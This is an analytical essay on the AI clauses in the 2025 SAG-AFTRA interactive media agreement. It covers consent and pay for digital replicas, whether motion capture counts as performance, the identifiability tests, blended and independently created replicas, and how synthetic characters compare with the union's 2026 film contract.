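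The union knowingly left this gap open. In its March 2025 proposal, it did not try to restrict AI characters with "no verifiable connection to existing Performers", which the committee described as a very large accommodation. In return, the union wanted a list of every such character within 90 days of the end of production, to measure the effect on hiring. It had dropped this request from its own draft by May 2. In their final offer, the employers acknowledged that generative AI could affect employment and promised regular meetings, but they offered no payment for these characters and no limits on their use.

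It would be hard to base a limit on synthetic characters on Elmaleh's argument about value, because that argument starts from an identifiable performance. A general model may have learned from thousands of recordings, and nobody can say how much each performer contributed to a character like the guard. A levy on synthetic characters, or a minimum number of human roles, would need a different justification, such as the importance of keeping acting viable as a career. Elmaleh hints at this justification when she talks about sustainable careers, but it isn't part of her three duties.

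Fair pay for replicas could even increase the replacement of performers, by giving studios a reason to prefer synthetic voices that don't belong to any real person. This is speculative, and a studio that wants a familiar character will still need the familiar voice.

Even when an AI voice is based on an identifiable performer, that performer's consent may not protect other actors. In May 2025, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who died in 2024, had agreed to such uses of his voice, and his family supported this one, according to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025).

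The union still filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary among the ten bargaining companies, on May 19. It filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints. The union alleged that Llama had "failed and refused to bargain in good faith" and had replaced work covered by the union without notice, Newsday reported.

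In its statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. Its objection concerned other people, including the actors who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games. The law firm Proskauer (2025) likewise described the dispute as being about process, not technology. SAG-AFTRA's statement does not mention Elmaleh, so it shows the union's position but not necessarily hers.

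Under her principle as she stated it, the actors who imitated Vader have no claim, because the replica copies Jones, not them. For them, the replica that extends Jones's work is a replacement. The union's charge relied on a separate right, the performers' collective right to bargain before a company replaces their work. This makes her case for a union stronger than her case for individual consent, since an actor who loses a part to someone else's replica has no consent to withhold. But the right to bargain doesn't let performers veto a replacement, and it applies only where a company has a union to bargain with.

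The case seems to have ended without a ruling on that right. Gaming Amigos reported on July 31, 2025, that the union had withdrawn the charge, citing posts on X that neither the union nor Epic had confirmed. The new contract had been in place for three weeks, which may explain a withdrawal.

Epic has since extended the technology to minor characters. An April 2026 update to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* describes a feature called Conversations, which lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players. Many of these builders would never have hired an actor, so the number of lost jobs may be small. But some would have asked a friend or a beginner to record a few lines, and Elmaleh started out recording lines for fan-made mods.

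## Which performers and which replicas should be covered

Elmaleh and the game companies could both endorse consent and pay and still disagree, because a company has these duties only toward people it counts as performers, and only for outputs it counts as replicas. Three weeks into the strike, *Video game actor on strike doesn’t want his performances to be considered* (Parvini, 2024) quoted Cooling repeating the companies' promise of consent and pay, this time to "anyone employed under the (contract)". In an undated letter to members, SAG-AFTRA said the companies' terms left out nearly all movement work and most voice work.

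### Whether movement is performance

Elmaleh told LAist that companies ask movement performers to run, walk, slip and fall like a soldier, a civilian or a stalking monster. The performers have to embody "someone specific" to make the character believable, and she said this "is obviously performance".

This is a good argument when a director asks a performer to play a character. A trained soldier and a frightened shopkeeper fall off a bridge differently, and someone has to work out how. The argument is weaker for a plain walk that a studio records once and uses for fifty villagers. The union added in its letter that companies keep hiring professional actors and stunt performers for movement, which suggests that the skill matters to them.

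Most of what is known about the employers' view comes from the union. In its March 2025 comparison chart, SAG-AFTRA said the companies had explicitly stated that they did not consider movement performers' work to be "performance". Noshir Dalal, who acted in *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*, told Parvini he had heard that the companies wanted to treat "some" movement work as data. Dalal's account is probably closer to their position, because their own draft covered visual performances in "scripted cinematic content", the story scenes that players watch, but left out movement during play.

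There are practical reasons for treating the two differently. Animators cut movement recordings into short clips and chain them together in response to the player's buttons, so one guard's stumble may combine several people's movements. The union accepted this older practice and asked for no new consent or pay for it. It was concerned about software that learns from the recordings and generates new movement. Brian Smith, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Parvini that a studio can use recordings from a previous game as training data for a new character. The stunt performer then loses the new job because of their earlier recordings.

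This complaint still holds if the recordings are called "data." Voice recordings stored on a computer are also data, and the companies agreed to treat those as performances.

Leaving out characters' movement during play also excludes a lot of performers' work. Dalal said players spend far more time controlling and fighting characters than watching the scenes he acts in. He had torn a tendon in his forearm swinging a sledgehammer for a motion capture session.

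The union wanted the contract to define performers as people who "speak, act, sing, move or in any other manner perform". During the strike, SAG-AFTRA (2024) published a contract for translated games that affirms that "Performer" includes motion capture and performance capture, but it binds only the companies that sign it. In the main negotiations, the two sides agreed to "reserve their respective positions" on what work the IMA covers, and the employers' final offer, which SAG-AFTRA posted, kept that wording. The question Elmaleh considered obvious therefore still seems open.

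The replica rules do cover some movement. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the ratified contract covers visual replicas that companies use to create scripted cinematic content. The performer who supplied the guard's movement may have a claim if a studio generates a new scene of him falling from the bridge, but probably not if he falls because a player pushed him.

Even if companies can't track movement during play well enough to pay for each use, they could still ask performers for permission on the day of the recording. In March, the union had proposed that companies that didn't track movement pay five times scale for each recorded session, to cover use in any game, including with AI. The proposal would have given movement performers money but apparently little say over later uses, so it fell short of Elmaleh's own three duties.

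### Three tests for a replica

The negotiators also had to decide how to tell whether an AI output is a replica of a particular person. Their drafts used three tests:

- **Source:** the company made the replica from that person's recordings.
- **Recognition:** the output is identifiable as that person.
- **Records:** contracts or other regular business records link the replica to that person.

Suppose the guard's actor also growls for a swamp troll, and the studio trains a model on the growls. The troll's voice passes the source test, and payroll records identify the actor, but even his friends might not recognize him. Now suppose a general voice model imitates the guard from a written prompt. Players recognize the voice at once, but nobody may be able to show which recordings the model was trained on.

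In March 2025, the union's draft covered a replica if it was "readily identifiable as or attributable to" a performer through business records, so either recognition or attribution was enough. The employers' draft covered a replica only if the company had made it primarily from covered performances, its output was "objectively identifiable" as the performer, and it was used "in lieu of" that performer. Most of the disagreement over hard cases comes from the union's draft requiring either of two conditions while the employers' draft required all three of its own.

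The committee said its animation contract already used business records in this way. It argued that without them, whether a replica was identifiable would depend on the employer's opinion. The employers had rejected records even though they wanted an objective standard. They may have had a better reason than the committee acknowledged, since a session log shows who was in the studio but not how much of their work remains in a model.

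SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in its May 2 chart that it had given way and accepted "objectively identifiable". Davis+Gilbert point out that the final contract doesn't define the phrase, and they expect disagreements with the union about it. A devoted fan, a casual player and voice-comparison software could give different answers about whether a replica is identifiable.

Under the drafts, a performer can be identifiable "in the role of a character", so the guard's actor should be covered even if his ordinary voice sounds nothing like the guard's. The union's claim that the test excluded most voice work therefore seems too strong, though it is more convincing for screams and grunts.

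The rule Elmaleh described to GamesBeat covers any material derived from an absent actor. It is closest to the source test, with records as the evidence. The actor doesn't have to be recognizable, so the rule covers the troll. But "derives" sets no minimum contribution, so the rule would need a threshold, such as the employers' "primarily", to exclude trivial contributions to a general model.

The committee she chaired ended up closer to the recognition test. In May, it wrote that the union had "no wish to police the specific inputs of companies", only to protect the performers affected by the output. A practical argument for this is that performers can hear a finished game but can't inspect a company's training data. However, this approach gives less protection to people whose work is hard to recognize.

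### Blended performances

Elmaleh warned the news agency AFP during the strike that blending several performers creates loopholes. If a studio trains an AI on three stunt performers to produce a troll's walk, the result may not be identifiable as any of them. Under a strict recognition test, the studio would then owe them nothing, even though it used all three performers' work.

The committee said the employers confirmed, when asked, that their definition required a one-to-one relationship between a character and an actor. It also said movement is "almost always blended". If so, the loophole covers most of movement performers' work, and a company can benefit from it without blending anything on purpose.

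The union's records test would have covered blends, but the clauses in the March chart don't say how to divide a fee among contributors. Paying three people in full for one walk could cost more than hiring one of them again, while splitting the fee requires an estimate of each person's share. Neither problem justifies paying nothing, but the employers had some reason to resist an open-ended obligation.

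### Old recordings and outside recordings

In March, the union wanted to cover every new AI use, regardless of when the performer made the recording. The employers offered to cover only work recorded after the contract took effect. Under that offer, a studio could have trained a model on years of archived sessions without asking anyone, and the committee said this limit made the protections "useless". By May 2, according to the committee, the employers had agreed to cover all work done under the IMA, however old. This was a large concession, since a studio may be able to replicate an established actor from archived recordings alone.

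For other material, the employers proposed the independently created digital replica, or ICDR. "Independently" is misleading, because the game company can make the replica itself. A replica is an ICDR if it is made mainly from recordings outside the IMA, such as a podcast interview, or by prompting a generative AI system with the performer's name.

The performer must also have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years and must not have an IMA job on the game. The output has to stand in for the performer and be objectively identifiable. The committee called such conditions "gates" and warned that the contract would not protect an output that failed any of them. For example, it would not cover a replica of an actor with a famous voice whose last union job was five years ago.

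ICDRs require written consent but have no minimum rate, except for real-time generation. Under the employers' final offer, performers would also have had to negotiate for contributions to the union's health and retirement plans, and they could not have suspended consent during a strike. The parties seem to have improved these terms before ratification, since the offer did not include the minimum for real-time generation, and Slator mentions ICDRs alongside ordinary replicas when describing the strike rule.

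The lack of a minimum payment matters to a little-known actor with a good podcast voice, because the studio could replace them with another. It hardly affects stars, who can ask for much more than scale. The missing minimum also gives studios a reason to train on the podcast instead of on game recordings.

The employers said they did not intend to use ICDRs to get around the ordinary rules. Davis+Gilbert describes a firmer safeguard, under which any "de minimis" use of IMA material turns an ICDR into an ordinary replica. The firm says there is no clear guidance on what "de minimis" means.

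Another exception applies when a performer has authorized an outside company to supply their replica. The game studio then needs no separate consent and has no duty to bargain. The committee warned members that any outside replica they license could end up in a game on these terms.

### Six cases

The March results below come from the union's charts, which quote both sides' clauses. The answer for blended movement under the employers' proposal relies on the committee's account of what the companies said in bargaining. The contract results combine the law firms' descriptions with the employers' final offer, which differs from the ratified terms in places.

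| Case | Union proposal, March 2025 | Employers' proposal, March 2025 | 2025 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead actor's recognizable voice, from game recordings | Covered | Covered if recorded after the contract took effect | Covered |
| Creature voice that few people would recognize | Covered if records link it to the actor | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Movement blended from several performers | Covered if records link it to them | Not covered, according to the union | Probably not covered |
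| Voice taken from a podcast | Covered | Not covered | Covered as an ICDR if the actor qualifies; usually no minimum pay |
| Prompt using a character's name | Covered if the character is uniquely associated with one performer | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Wholly synthetic voice | No consent or pay, but a report to the union | No consent, pay or report | No consent or pay |

It is unclear whether the creature voice is covered. A growl may not be identifiable as any particular performer's, but the payment clause counts one "monster" sound as a line, which would make little sense if monsters could never qualify. An arbitrator might well side with the performer. The performer's position is worse if the game generates new roars for the troll during play, because the real-time rules cover only "voiced dialogue". In May, the union had tried to widen this to "vocal Material" to include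 creature sounds.

A blended performance could also qualify if one person supplied most of it and players could recognize that person's style. The contract protects replicas of a "specific" performer, and it is unclear how much blending would make a replica no longer fit that description.

The podcast case has a less obvious gap if the guard's actor is already working on the game and the studio builds his replica entirely from a podcast. Under the wording of the final offer, the replica wouldn't be an ordinary replica, because its source is outside the IMA, or an ICDR, because he has a job on the game. The committee seems to have assumed that he would get full protection. In May, it proposed a clause that would have guaranteed this, but the employers left it out of their final offer.

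That clause would also have covered prompts that use a character's name, provided the company intended the output to be identifiable as a performer. The companies own their characters and have a fair claim to type those names into their own software. The committee answered that the output could still sound like the actor and replace them. This is the better argument if the purpose is to protect performers from imitations of themselves, because a company that wants the guard's voice could otherwise leave out the actor's name and ask for the guard.

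The rules can exempt even a covered replica when the change is small. The final offer exempted alterations that are "substantially as scripted, performed, and/or recorded". A studio could presumably change "the bridge is flooded" to "the north bridge is flooded" without asking. That seems harmless, but the offer didn't specify which script counts. The union's 2026 film and television agreement addresses this by counting only a script the performer received by the day they performed the scene, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

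The film agreement also sets a minimum payment for ICDRs, equal to the rate for a day's acting, and adds residuals where a human performance would earn them. The comparison with games is loose, because in film an ICDR is a replica the producer did not create, such as one the performer already had. Still, the film studios had also insisted on free bargaining for ICDRs before they agreed to a minimum.

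### Wholly synthetic characters

None of the three tests helps when a character can't be traced to anybody. For games, the employers' final offer promised little beyond regular meetings. The union's film and television contract already went further before 2026. It required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a "Synthetic", an AI-generated character that gives the clear impression of being a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one.

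The 2026 agreement, which members ratified with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily, strengthened that process. Producers say they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They have to show this value compared with both a human performer and a digital replica. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned.

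TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the agreement doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argued that the uncertainty would deter studios, and he expected the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into a shooting schedule. That may deter a cautious studio, but a vague standard also leaves an arbitrator free to accept a weak excuse.

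The union was expected to seek a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal was unacceptable because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. The levy would have directly removed the saving on wages, while the bargaining process adds delay and legal risk.

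Game companies could not copy the film rule unchanged. A cartoonish shopkeeper or a troll may never give the impression of a human performer, and studios have long made expressive characters without actors. A studio also couldn't spend a month negotiating over each of a game's two hundred minor characters. A workable version might cover speaking roles for which studios normally hire actors, with one negotiation for the whole cast. Film studios accepted their rule before they had much use for synthetic performers, but a game company that already generates its minor characters' voices would give up real savings under such a rule.
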